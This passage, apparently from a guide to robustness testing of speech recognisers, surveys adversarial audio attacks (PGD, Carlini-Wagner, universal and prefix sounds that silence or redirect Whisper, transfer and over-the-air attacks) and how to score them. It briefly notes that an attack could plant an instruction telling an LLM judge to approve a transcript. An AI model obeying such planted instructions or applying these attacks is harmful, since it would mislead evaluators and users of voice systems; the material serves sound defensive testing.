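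Word error rate (WER) is undefined for a recording without speech because it divides by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero. The tester can instead report the share of such recordings for which the model outputs any text. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, every OpenAI version of Whisper that was tested produced words for all 4,421 clips without speech.

### WER increase

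The WER increase is the WER under a perturbation minus the WER on clean speech. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) call it WER degradation in *Speech Robust Bench* and use it to compare recognisers under attack. The subtraction removes errors unrelated to the attack, such as mistakes in the reference transcript, if they affect both measurements equally.

It can also make an inaccurate recogniser look robust. The table shows their results for Spanish speech under PGD, averaged over SNR limits from 10 to 40 dB. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

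| Recogniser | Clean WER | WER increase, in points | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-1B | 3.2% | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 5.8% | 65.0 | 70.8% |
| MMS-1B | 15.7% | 53.8 | 69.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 25.7% | 33.8 | 59.5% |
| Whisper base | 14.8% | 159.5 | 174.3% |

An attack raises the WER of MMS-1B by 11 points less than that of Whisper large-v2. Their transcripts under attack are almost equally bad, though, and nearly all of the difference comes from the errors that MMS-1B makes on clean speech. A recogniser that makes more errors on clean speech has fewer correct words to lose. The wav2vec model has the lowest WER under attack and the smallest increase, but its WER on clean speech is already about 26%. A report should give the clean WER, the attacked WER and the increase.

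The last row shows the effect of inserted words. Substitutions and deletions together can't exceed 100%, so Whisper base must have inserted at least 74 words for every 100 spoken.

### Measuring changed meaning

Researchers have tried two main replacements for counting words. Embedding measures use a neural network to turn each text into vectors and compare the vectors. The other approach uses a large language model (LLM) to judge the transcript against the reference.

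Some studies test these measures by showing people a reference and two transcripts, then checking whether the measure gives the better score to the transcript people chose. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test in French. When the judges were unanimous, WER matched their choice in 63% of pairs, CER in 77%, the best established embedding measure in 90% and the best LLM in 94%. Much of CER's shortfall comes from ties. It gave both transcripts the same score in 17% of pairs and gave the rejected transcript the better score in only about 6%, roughly as often as the best LLM did.

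Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, ran a similar test on 1,000 English comparisons with 119 annotators. WER matched the annotators' unanimous choices 75% of the time, and CER matched them 86% of the time. The best embedding measure did slightly better than CER, but the difference was not statistically significant. Annotators were unanimous on only 48% of comparisons, and they were told to consider fluency as well as meaning. The test therefore doesn't show that CER can detect a reversed command, and the kitchen example shows that CER can rank a reversed command as better than a harmless error.

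To address that problem, Gu and colleagues divide the transcript into short segments. An LLM answers a fixed set of questions about each segment that differs from the reference, using the surrounding sentences as context. Fixed rules then label the difference as consequential or not. Their Semantic Impact Error Rate counts only errors in consequential segments but still divides by the length of the reference. In the kitchen example, it should be 20% for "turn on" and 0% for "a kitchen lights".

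The same reversal occurred in real transcripts of a talk. One recogniser dropped the "not" from "you have not changed the story", for a WER of 8.33%. Another kept it but added "uh, well", for a WER of 16.67%. Measured against the majority view of five annotators, the method found 83% of the consequential errors, and 86% of those it flagged were consequential. Asking the same LLM directly gave 73% and 76%, respectively. The embedding measure BERTScore found 91%, but only 21% of the segments it flagged were consequential.

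A simpler score is the share of recordings whose meaning is lost. It is the closest match to robust accuracy, because each recording either passes or fails. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*, have an LLM compare each transcript with its reference in both orders, repeat this three times and take a majority vote. On 120 examples, its verdicts correlated with average human scores at 0.83 to 0.90, slightly higher than those of individual experts. But a judge that works for whole sentences may not work for fragments. When Gu and colleagues applied an earlier judge of this type to single segments, only 30% of those it flagged were consequential.

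Whether an error matters also depends on what the transcript is used for. In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians rated how far errors in transcripts of patients' speech would change their understanding of the patient's condition. WER and the embedding measures tracked these ratings poorly. An LLM judge, with instructions tuned on other examples from the same study, matched the final ratings in 90% of 50 test cases. With only 50 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. The clinicians had agreed on only 79% of cases before discussing their differences.

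Measured agreement with human raters depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM's scores for text summaries with experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of the same summaries. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

The speech studies also used ordinary recognition errors, which may differ from those that attacks produce. A targeted attack could even insert an instruction for the LLM judge to approve the transcript. Before relying on a judge, a tester should have people rate a sample of attacked transcripts and report how often the judge's ratings match theirs. If a model acts on spoken instructions, the tester should also check its actions, because one wrong name can send a correct-looking request to the wrong tool.

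## Attacking one recording at a time with full access to the recogniser

The most damaging perturbations are usually built for a single recording by an attacker who has the recogniser's weights and plenty of time to search. Few real attackers have both, but testers assume they do because the result comes closest to the worst case. The WER an attack reaches is a lower bound on the highest WER possible within the perturbation budget, and a better search might raise that bound.

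### Untargeted PGD at a fixed SNR

The tester chooses a minimum SNR and converts it to an L2 budget ε for each recording. At 35 dB, ε is 1.8% of the recording's L2 norm. PGD then adjusts the waveform to raise the recogniser's loss on the correct transcript. Each step is a fixed fraction of ε, such as a tenth.

The search can start from the clean recording. Unlike squared deviation, this loss has a nonzero gradient there, because a recogniser never gives the correct transcript a probability of exactly 1.

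The loss is a stand-in for WER, which counts whole-word errors and so has no useful gradient. In an encoder-decoder model, the loss measures how probable each correct token is when the model is also given the correct tokens before it. During transcription, the model is given its own earlier tokens instead, including any mistakes, so the loss doesn't account for how one error can lead to others.

The loss can also direct the search to the wrong words. If the model gives a correct token the probability p, the gradient of −log p with respect to the model's raw score for that token has size 1 − p. This size is 0.01 for a token the model still gets right with p = 0.99, but almost 1 for a token the attack has already driven down to p = 0.0001. PGD may therefore keep lowering the probability of words that are already transcribed wrongly, instead of changing those that are still correct. The tester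 should transcribe the recording at intervals and keep the version with the highest WER, which may not be the one with the highest loss.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that produces a sentence y_t chosen by the attacker. It minimises

c · L(f(x + δ), y_t) + ‖δ‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first term falls as the target sentence becomes more probable, and the second keeps the perturbation small. A larger c puts more weight on producing the target sentence. The attack starts with a high cap ε on the change to each sample, which makes the target easy to reach, and lowers the cap after each success.

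Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, used this attack on Whisper. They started with a cap of 0.1, which gives an SNR of about 15 dB, and multiplied it by 0.7 each time Whisper produced the target, up to eight times. Each reduction raises the SNR by about 3 dB if the noise shrinks in proportion, so all eight bring it to about 40 dB. They found the first token of the target especially hard to obtain, so they doubled its weight in the loss.

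The 1 − p weighting helps this attack. It now applies to the tokens of the target sentence, so the search concentrates on those the model doesn't yet produce.

A successful targeted attack shows that an attacker can choose the words, and that an untargeted attack of the same size exists, since the transcript is wrong. A failure is harder to interpret because the target may be too long for the recording. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used only targets with at most six speech sounds per second of audio when it measured how many steps an attack needs.

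### Searches without gradients

Genetic search keeps a population of perturbed recordings and scores each by the recogniser's loss on the correct transcript. It then combines the best ones and adds random changes to build the next generation. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it. But a ten-second recording has 160,000 samples to adjust, and each trial returns a single score. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) points out that searches that edit the waveform also have difficulty exploring a model's behaviour while keeping the audio natural.

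The Kenansville attack alters a recording without using the recogniser. It splits the recording into frequency components and deletes the weakest ones until the SNR, with the deleted part counted as noise, falls to the chosen level. People hardly notice the change, but a recogniser that relies on faint high frequencies may fail. The attack tests only for that weakness, so a model that passes could still be vulnerable to almost any other attack.

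### Seven recognisers in 2022

Olivier and Raj ran all four attacks on seven models trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Two used LSTMs, an older recurrent design that processes audio in order and retains information from earlier in the recording. The other five used Transformers. They ran PGD for 100 steps, genetic search for 2,000 and Carlini-Wagner for 5,000, and used only 100 recordings for the two slower attacks. They limited the noise that genetic search could add to the equivalent of an average SNR of 20 dB.

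| Recogniser | Clean WER | Carlini-Wagner success | SNR of that attack | WER under genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| LSTM with CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer with CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours of transcribed speech | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% |
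| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

Genetic search greatly underestimated the large wav2vec model's vulnerability. It raised the model's WER by only about 8 points, while the Carlini-Wagner attack made the same model output a chosen sentence every time with about a sixteenth of the noise energy. Frequency removal was even less effective and had no significant effect above 20 dB. The results originally published for frequency removal were stronger, but the published examples started from poorer recordings, so the attack may work mainly on speech that is already difficult to recognise.

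The LSTM models look the most robust under Carlini-Wagner, but under PGD they had higher error rates than the Transformers. The reversal may come partly from what the two attacks measure. PGD measures how much of a transcript an attacker can corrupt, while Carlini-Wagner measures how precisely an attacker can control it. A change at one moment alters an LSTM's memory for everything that follows, which might make its transcript easy to corrupt but hard to control. Olivier and Raj offer no cause and describe the reversal as harder to explain than their other main finding.

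Encoder-decoders resisted both attacks better than encoder-only models. The researchers suspect that the extra depth makes the gradients less helpful to an attacker without making the model more robust. Carlini-Wagner's 100% success on the Transformer encoder-decoder supports this, since it shows that damaging perturbations existed at 37 dB.

More recent results suggest that the 66% success rate for the LSTM encoder-decoder was also partly due to a failure of the search. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, ran Carlini-Wagner for 4,000 steps on 100 LibriSpeech recordings per model. Their recurrent encoder-decoder produced the exact target sentence for 99% to 100% of them. The attack needed more noise on this model than on a Transformer, with a segmental SNR of 13 to 17 dB compared with 28 dB. They used slightly fewer steps than Olivier and Raj,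 so the higher success rate must have another cause, such as different target sentences or differently trained models.

### Whisper

OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of varied speech, and it handles background noise unusually well. Olivier and Raj tested whether this robustness extends to adversarial noise. They ran PGD for 200 steps on 75 recordings and Carlini-Wagner for 2,000 steps on 17, with the target "OK Google, browse to evil.com". For comparison, they attacked a Transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit, trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives results for this Transformer and five of the nine versions of Whisper, where ".en" marks an English-only version.

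| Recogniser | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, PGD at 40 dB | WER, PGD at 35 dB | Targeted success | Average SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Whisper base.en | 64.7% | 81.7% | 92.8% | 100% | 38.7 dB |
| Whisper medium.en | 40.3% | 39.3% | 52.9% | 76.5% | 40.5 dB |
| Whisper small | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
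| Whisper medium | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| Whisper large | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

Whisper small is the closest match to the SpeechBrain model in size and clean accuracy. It made far fewer errors than the SpeechBrain model in white noise but about as many under PGD, so its varied training data gave it no advantage against untargeted attacks. Whisper large had a WER of about a third when random noise was as loud as the speech, and PGD produced the same WER with a ten-thousandth of the noise energy.

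The targeted attack fooled every version of Whisper on at least 9 of the 17 recordings, and for six of the nine versions the average SNR was above 35 dB. The larger multilingual versions needed more noise, which Olivier and Raj think may mean that multilingual training helps a little. With only 17 recordings, though, even the difference between Whisper small (9 successes) and Whisper large (14) could easily be chance. Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only above 30 dB, which doesn't fit the averages of 29.5 and 26.6 dB for the two largest multilingual models. If those averages cover the counted successes, a strict 30 dB limit would lower those two models' success rates.

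The Carlini-Wagner results show that PGD was too weak to find the worst case. On the SpeechBrain model, Carlini-Wagner produced the target from every recording at an average of 37 dB. The target has almost no words in common with an audiobook sentence, so each success means a WER of nearly 100% against what the speaker said. PGD was allowed louder noise, at 35 dB, but reached a WER of only 76%. The gap is wider for medium.en, where the 13 targeted successes alone imply an average WER of about 76% at around 40 dB, compared with 39% for PGD. The samples are small and the SNRs are averages, but the worst-case WER for untargeted attacks is probably well above the PGD figures. Some of the apparent robustness of the larger Whisper models may therefore reflect how hard it is to find effective perturbations, even though they exist.

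Multilingual Whisper can also be attacked through its language detection, which runs before transcription if the user doesn't specify a language. Detection is an easy target because it is a classification task with a fixed list of answers. Olivier and Raj used 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB to make Whisper medium detect the wrong language. Its WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which were rare in its training data, and by 16 to 60 points for well-represented languages such as English and Italian. A test that fixes the language in advance would miss this weakness.

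### Recognisers tested in 2026

Newer recognisers are no harder to attack. Nafez and colleagues attacked four, including Whisper large-v3-turbo and MMS-1B, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech. At an SNR of at least 27 dB, the attack raised the WER from 13–38% on clean speech to 102–171%. Their version of PGD takes 50 steps, follows a running average of past gradients, and halves the step size whenever the loss has not improved for ten steps.

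Whisper and the CTC models reached WERs above 100% in different ways. Whisper repeated itself in loops or wrote fluent text unrelated to the audio. For example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. The CTC models broke words into pieces, so the Polish "zbiory byty obfite" became "z biory ble o bfte". That transcript has a WER of 167%, because five wrong words replace three, but a character error rate of only 33%. A reader might still guess part of the original from it, but couldn't tell from the invented subtitle that anything had gone wrong. Comparing these designs under attack therefore requires both error rates.

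Targeted attacks also still work. Pizarro and colleagues made Whisper output the exact target text for 92% to 100% of recordings, and a CTC model built on wav2vec 2.0 for 100%. However, the perturbations were sensitive to numerical precision, the number of bits the computer uses for each calculation. When they built attacks on Whisper at 32-bit precision and ran the model at one of two 16-bit settings, exact matches fell from 100% to 28%. A tester who attacks a model at one precision and scores it at another could mistake the drop for robustness. Optimising the attack for several precisions at once avoids the problem. On German speech, this attack succeeded against the CTC model every time, with a segmental SNR of 17 to 19 dB.

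### Signs that the search was too weak

As with the attacks on traffic forecasts, a full-access search has failed if a more restricted attack does more damage within the same limit.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on live speech that uses only the start of a sentence. A language model predicts the next words, and a second network uses the prediction to generate three seconds of noise before the speaker reaches them. At 20 dB, the best version raised the word error rate of a wav2vec 2.0 model from 2% to 35.6%. The paper compares this with projected gradient descent (PGD) on the same three-second window, given the whole recording and the correct transcript. It describes PGD as a ceiling, but PGD reached an error rate of only 17.0% in that setting and 12% to 17% across all settings.

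A weak PGD search is a simpler explanation for the gap than Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the language model's predictions make up for not hearing the rest of the sentence. The generated noise met the same 20 dB limit, so a full-access attacker could have used it too, and the best such attack must reach at least 35.6%. In the same setting, even one fixed noise for all recordings slightly outperformed PGD, at 17.4%. The PGD attack took 40 steps of 0.2ε, a step size taken from *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021), which used it on an older recogniser. The same generator without text is a fairer comparison, and it reached 15.2%, which suggests that the text helped. However, giving the generator the words that the speaker was about to say, as the recogniser would transcribe them, produced only 23.5%, so the accuracy of the predictions can't explain the gain.

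As with regression, the tester should also keep running the search until a plot of WER or targeted success against the number of steps goes flat. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* plotted success this way, checking the transcript every 100 steps, and some recordings still hadn't produced their target after 5,000 steps. A flat curve shows only that this search has stopped improving, and it may not have found the strongest attack.

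Restarting the attack several times makes the result more reliable. *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (2019) keeps the run with the highest loss, but for a recogniser the tester should keep the one with the highest word error rate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that extra PGD runs typically lower a model's accuracy by a few more percentage points. If restarts change the result much more than that, a single run was unreliable. If the recogniser behaves randomly, *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) recommends averaging the gradient over several runs of the model before each step.

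More steps and restarts won't help if the loss points the search in the wrong direction, so the tester should try several losses. One option is to stop counting a token once the model gets it wrong, so the attack focuses on the words that are still correct. Another is to run a targeted attack towards an unrelated sentence and score it as untargeted. This is an option because Carlini-Wagner caused errors on Whisper that PGD had missed. Carlini and colleagues recommend using substantially different attacks and tuning each one, because an attack's default settings suit the models its designers tested it on.

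Speech has no ready-made equivalent of AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks for images. Nafez and colleagues could adapt only two of its four attacks, because the other two need a ranking of class scores or a boundary between classes. They kept a version of PGD that adjusts its step size and a gradient-free attack that changes random patches of the spectrogram. They compared this ensemble with other attacks by how well each transferred to a second model, so the results don't show which attack is strongest with full access.

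Plotting WER against SNR can reveal failures of the attack that a test at a single budget would miss. Every perturbation allowed at 40 dB is also allowed at 35 dB, so the worst-case WER can't fall as the budget grows. If the measured WER does fall, the tester should carry the stronger result over to the larger budget and look for the cause. At 0 dB, an L2 budget is large enough to cancel the recording completely (δ = −x) and leave silence. No recogniser can transcribe speech from silence, so the WER has to reach about 100% by then. If it levels off at 60%, the search is failing, however robust the model seems at 30 dB.

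The range of budgets should be wide enough to show the budget at which the model fails. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) ran 100 steps of PGD and capped the change to each sample at values from 0.0001 to 0.02. Repeating attacks at many budgets takes time, especially if they are targeted. On Whisper medium, Olivier and Raj needed about 2 minutes per recording for PGD and 25 minutes for Carlini-Wagner on one A100 GPU. At those speeds, running PGD on 75 recordings at five SNRs would take about 12 hours, and a single Carlini-Wagner test on 100 recordings would take about 42 hours.

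Even a thorough waveform search covers only perturbations that are small when measured sample by sample. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters the features a speech network extracts from a recording, then generates new audio from them. Attacks built this way on Whisper-small also worked on defended versions of Whisper-tiny and Whisper-large, and people transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of only 5.47%.

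## Sounds that work across recordings, models and rooms

To build an attack for one recording, an attacker needs the whole recording in advance, the recogniser's weights and minutes of computation, and the resulting file must reach the model unchanged. Someone who wants to disrupt a live conversation doesn't have the recording in advance and can't control the file. Pizarro and colleagues found that even a change of numerical precision can make most targeted attacks on Whisper fail, and playing a sound through a loudspeaker in a room alters it far more. A 100% success rate on files therefore overstates the danger to a voice assistant in a kitchen.

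The same test also misses sounds played before the speaker begins, because it only adds noise on top of speech. It counts the computation for each attack separately, although an attacker can compute a reusable sound once and play it any number of times. It also can't show whether keeping a model's weights secret would protect the model.

Three harder tests address these gaps by holding something back from the search: the recordings, the model or the room.

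### One perturbation for many recordings

A universal perturbation is a single sound built to work on many recordings. The tester fits it on one set of recordings by solving

maximise the average of L(f(x + δ), y) over the training recordings, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

and then measures its effect on recordings that the search never used, preferably from other speakers and another dataset. The usual score for an untargeted attack is the average WER. It needs two baselines, the WER on clean speech and the WER with ordinary noise of the same loudness.

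Xie and colleagues compared PGD with a universal noise that covered three seconds of each recording at 20 dB. The noise raised the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 model from 2% to between 10% and 19%. It did more damage than PGD in 3 of the 12 settings, which is another sign that their PGD search was too weak.

*Whispering Under the Eaves* points out that doing more damage has usually taken much louder noise. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) built one sound that disrupts transcription and makes a speaker-identification system name a person the attacker chooses. They count an attack on transcription as successful if at least half the characters come out wrong. The sound succeeded on every recording with Whisper-small, which they used to build it, and on 60% to 84% of recordings with three commercial Chinese recognisers.

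However, its SNR was −7 dB, so the noise had five times the energy of the speech. An earlier universal attack in the same comparison succeeded on 100% of recordings with all three commercial recognisers, but its noise had about 150 times the energy of the speech. Ranking the methods by success rate alone would put the loudest first. Sun and colleagues included a masking penalty to hide the noise, but removing it changed the SNR by less than 0.1 dB and barely affected a predicted quality score, which was about 1.6 out of 5 either way. They don't report results for ordinary noise at −7 dB, but Whisper large gets about a third of words wrong even when white noise is only as loud as the speech, so some of the damage may come from loudness rather than adversarial design.

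### The sound that silences Whisper

Whisper ends each transcript by producing a special end token. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a 0.64-second sound that, when placed before the speech, makes the model produce this token first, leaving the transcript empty. They fitted a separate sound for each of eight versions of Whisper on LibriSpeech's development set and tested it on the test set.

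It silenced the model on 97.8% to 99.7% of test recordings. The average transcript shrank from about 18 words to less than one. A random sound in the same position had no effect. The table shows the share of recordings silenced for the four multilingual versions. The other English datasets contain TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short clips read by volunteers, and the translation test used French, German, Russian and Korean speech.

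| Whisper version | LibriSpeech | Three other English datasets | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.6% | 99.0–99.3% | 94.2–99.9% |
| base | 99.5% | 97.4–99.9% | 7.9–73.1% |
| small | 98.7% | 93.5–99.5% | 39.2–65.7% |
| medium | 97.8% | 95.2–96.9% | 10.5–50.7% |

The sound works almost as well on new kinds of English speech as on audiobooks, but when the models translate speech, it works reliably only on the smallest one. The translation test changed both the task and the language spoken, so either change could have weakened the attack.

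The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For Whisper medium, the clean transcripts averaged 43 words where the attack failed and 17 where it succeeded. Even when it failed, the attack shortened transcripts from an average of 43 words to 25, mainly through deletions. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) makes partial suppression the goal. A tester who counts only empty transcripts would miss such an attack, so average transcript length is also worth reporting.

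### Inserting and replacing words

*GhostPrefix* extends the idea of adding a sound before the speech to three goals: inserting a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript while leaving the rest unchanged, replacing the whole transcript with a chosen sentence, and causing as many errors as possible.

Insertion worked on an average of 97.6% of LibriSpeech test recordings across 13 recognisers. To check whether the rest of the transcript changed, the researchers deleted the inserted phrase and computed the WER of the remaining text against the model's transcript of the clean recording. The WER was 1% to 4% for the wav2vec 2.0 and Omnilingual models but 10% to 21% for Whisper, so the attack often changed other parts of Whisper's transcripts too.

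Replacement worked on 93.4% of recordings, but the researchers report this result only for the eight encoder-decoder models. In these models, the decoder stops once it has written the attacker's sentence and the end token, so it doesn't transcribe the speech that follows. A CTC model makes a separate prediction for every frame, which limits how much a short sound at the start can affect later predictions.

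The success of the untargeted attacks depended heavily on the choice of loss. When the search maximised the loss on the words of the transcript, the WER of Whisper large-v3 reached only 16%, and a tester who had tried only this loss would have called the model robust. When the search instead pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for clean speech, the WER was 103%.

### Why SNR says little about a sound that comes first

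If a sound ends before the speech starts, the SNR over the speech is infinite, however loud the sound is. The SNR over the whole recording then depends mostly on how long the person talks.

Raina and colleagues instead cap the amplitude of each sample of the sound at 0.02, where the maximum is 1. They argue that a sound so short and quiet won't seem suspicious, but they support this with spectrograms rather than listening tests. They expect it to sound like static, and no speech plays at the same time to mask it.

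For its tests with loudspeakers, *GhostPrefix* shapes the sound to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. It reports an SNR there too, but this one compares the attack with the notification or horn it imitates. Higher values should mean a better imitation, yet listeners' ratings ran the other way:

| Recogniser attacked | SNR against the imitated sound | Naturalness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 12.6 dB | 2.9 |
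| Omnilingual, 300 million parameters | 17.7 dB | 2.6 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 25.1 dB | 2.4 |

Real everyday sounds scored 4.1. Ratings varied widely between listeners and clips, so the order of the three attacks may be due to chance, but SNR can't replace the listening test.

### From one model to another

In a transfer test, the tester builds the attack on one model, the source, and plays it unchanged to another, the target. The tester scores the target's transcripts as usual. If a targeted attack doesn't transfer at all, the WER against the attacker's sentence stays near 100%.

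In early tests, targeted attacks made for one copy of DeepSpeech2, an older recurrent recogniser, failed even on a second copy trained in the same way. Olivier and Raj repeated the test in 2022 with newer models. They limited PGD to an SNR of 25 dB and also transferred the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Source | Target | WER under PGD | WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder, same encoder | 121% | 86% |
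| Transformer with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
| LSTM with CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

The two base models started from the same encoder, which was trained by self-supervision: it learned from untranscribed audio by matching its own representations of each recording. Its developers then fine-tuned it on transcribed speech, using 960 hours for one model and 100 for the other. PGD attacks transferred between these two models with almost no loss of effect, and about half the words of the attacker's sentence transferred in one direction. PGD did much less damage between the pairs in the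 second and third rows, which had no encoder in common, and the attacker's sentence was almost entirely lost.

Olivier and Raj suspect that self-supervised pretraining makes transfer possible. If fine-tuning leaves much of the encoder's behaviour intact, a perturbation that distorts the public encoder's output will also distort the output of private models built from it. They tested this by attacking the pretrained encoder directly, without transcripts, to push its output away from the output for clean speech. At 20 dB, the two base models fine-tuned from that encoder had WERs of 82% and 96%, while no other model exceeded 24%. Attackers can therefore use a public encoder to target a company's fine-tuned model even if the company never releases its own weights.

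A shared starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the last row of the table shows partial targeted transfer between separately pretrained encoders of different sizes. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) followed this up with a stronger attack in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They built perturbations on two large self-supervised models at once, at an average SNR of 30 dB, and used a third model to choose the best version. They then tested the perturbations on 12 other models and measured the share of the attacker's words that appeared in the transcripts, calculated as 1 minus the WER against the attacker's sentence.

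| Target models | Share of attacker's words | WER against what was said, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Six self-supervised, pretrained on the same kind of data as the sources | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two self-supervised, pretrained on partly or wholly different data | 20–22% | 100% |
| Four without self-supervision | 6–8% | 63–91% |

To isolate the cause, the researchers trained wav2vec 2.0 networks without the self-supervised stage. Attacks rarely transferred between these and the pretrained versions in either direction. The networks without self-supervised pretraining were less accurate, so the researchers added pretrained models with similar or higher error rates, and pretraining still explained the difference in transfer.

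Their explanation is that self-supervision leads separately trained models to learn overlapping features. A targeted attack needs a lot of overlap because it has to produce a whole sequence of characters, whereas an untargeted attack only has to cause enough errors. The last row of the table fits this account. The four models without self-supervision resisted the attacker's sentence but still got most words wrong, at a noise level that Olivier and Raj roughly describe as imperceptible. The finding that attacks don't transfer between recognisers therefore applied to attacks aiming for a chosen sentence, and was partly a result of weak attacks.

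Results from 2026 on transfer between models are mixed. When Xie and colleagues trained their noise generator on wav2vec 2.0 and tested it on HuBERT, another self-supervised model, the WER rose from about 2% to between 9% and 19%. Noise trained on HuBERT had a weaker effect on wav2vec 2.0, where the WER was between 4% and 12%. On Whisper-small, all of their attacks left the WER within about 1.5 points of its clean value of 4%. They suggest that Whisper's decoder uses context to repair damaged sounds, and that its varied training data and frequency-based input also help. They did not test transfer from Whisper to other models, but *Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports that its feature-based attack transfers from Whisper-small to self-supervised CTC models.

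The sound that silences Whisper doesn't transfer between the sizes tested. A sound built for Whisper tiny silenced 0% of recordings on base, small and medium, and one built for medium also silenced 0% on the other three. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end token. A word such as "zoo" has the same sound whichever model processes it, but the end token corresponds to no real sound, so each model represents it in its own arbitrary way. Fitting one sound to several models at once worked only partly. One such sound silenced the English-only versions of tiny and base on 98% and 99% of recordings but had no effect on small.

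Testers should not count a model among the targets if they used it to choose the best attack, just as they should not count a recording used in the search as a test recording.

### Simulating a room

A microphone picks up the direct sound from a loudspeaker, followed by weaker copies reflected from the walls and furniture. The room impulse response, h, describes this pattern. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker produced a single sharp click. The recording of any other sound x is the convolution of the two:

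recorded(n) = Σₘ x(m) · h(n − m)

If h contains the direct click and one echo at 40% strength 30 milliseconds later, the microphone records the original sound plus a copy at 40% strength, 30 milliseconds late.

An attacker rarely knows the room, so the search averages over many simulated ones:

maximise the average over rooms h of P(y_t | h ∗ (x + δ))

Here y_t is the attacker's sentence and ∗ stands for convolution. Every few steps, the search simulates a new room with a random size, loudspeaker and microphone positions, and reverberation time (the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB). Convolution is differentiable, so gradients pass through the simulated room to the waveform.

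### What the Imperio study measured

Schönherr and colleagues used this method in 2020 against Kaldi, an open-source recogniser in which a neural network identifies speech sounds and a separate search assembles them into words. They built 20 attacks for each condition and played the usable ones five times each in real rooms, with the loudspeaker about 2 to 4 metres from the microphone when nothing blocked the path between them. An attack succeeded if Kaldi could transcribe it exactly as the target sentence. The WERs below are also measured against that sentence, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

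| Condition | Reverberation time | WER against the target | Successful attacks, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.42 s | 33% | 2 |
| Laboratory | 0.51 s | 42% | 2 |
| Laboratory | 0.65 s | 69% | 2 |
| Laboratory, noise limited by masking thresholds | 0.42 s | 70% | 2 |
| Lecture room, clear path / blocked path | 0.80 s | 40% / 71% | 2 / 0 |
| Meeting room, clear path / blocked path | 0.74 s | 55% / 62% | 1 / 0 |
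| Office, clear path / blocked path | 0.64 s | 74% / 83% | 1 / 1 |

In the laboratory, which had adjustable acoustics, more reverberation weakened the attack. Across real rooms, reverberation time was a poor predictor of the attack's success, since the attack worked best in the lecture room, which had the longest. To test blocked paths, the researchers put the loudspeaker under a table or, for the office, outside the open door.

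They also moved the microphone from 1 to 6 metres away. The WER against the target generally rose with distance. With the masking limit, it rose more slowly beyond about 2 metres, and without the limit, it fell at the longer distances.

Limiting the noise with masking thresholds to make it less audible doubled the WER against the target but raised the segmental SNR only from 3.2 to 5.5 dB. Both SNRs mean there was a lot of noise, although segmental SNR also counts noise that people can't hear.

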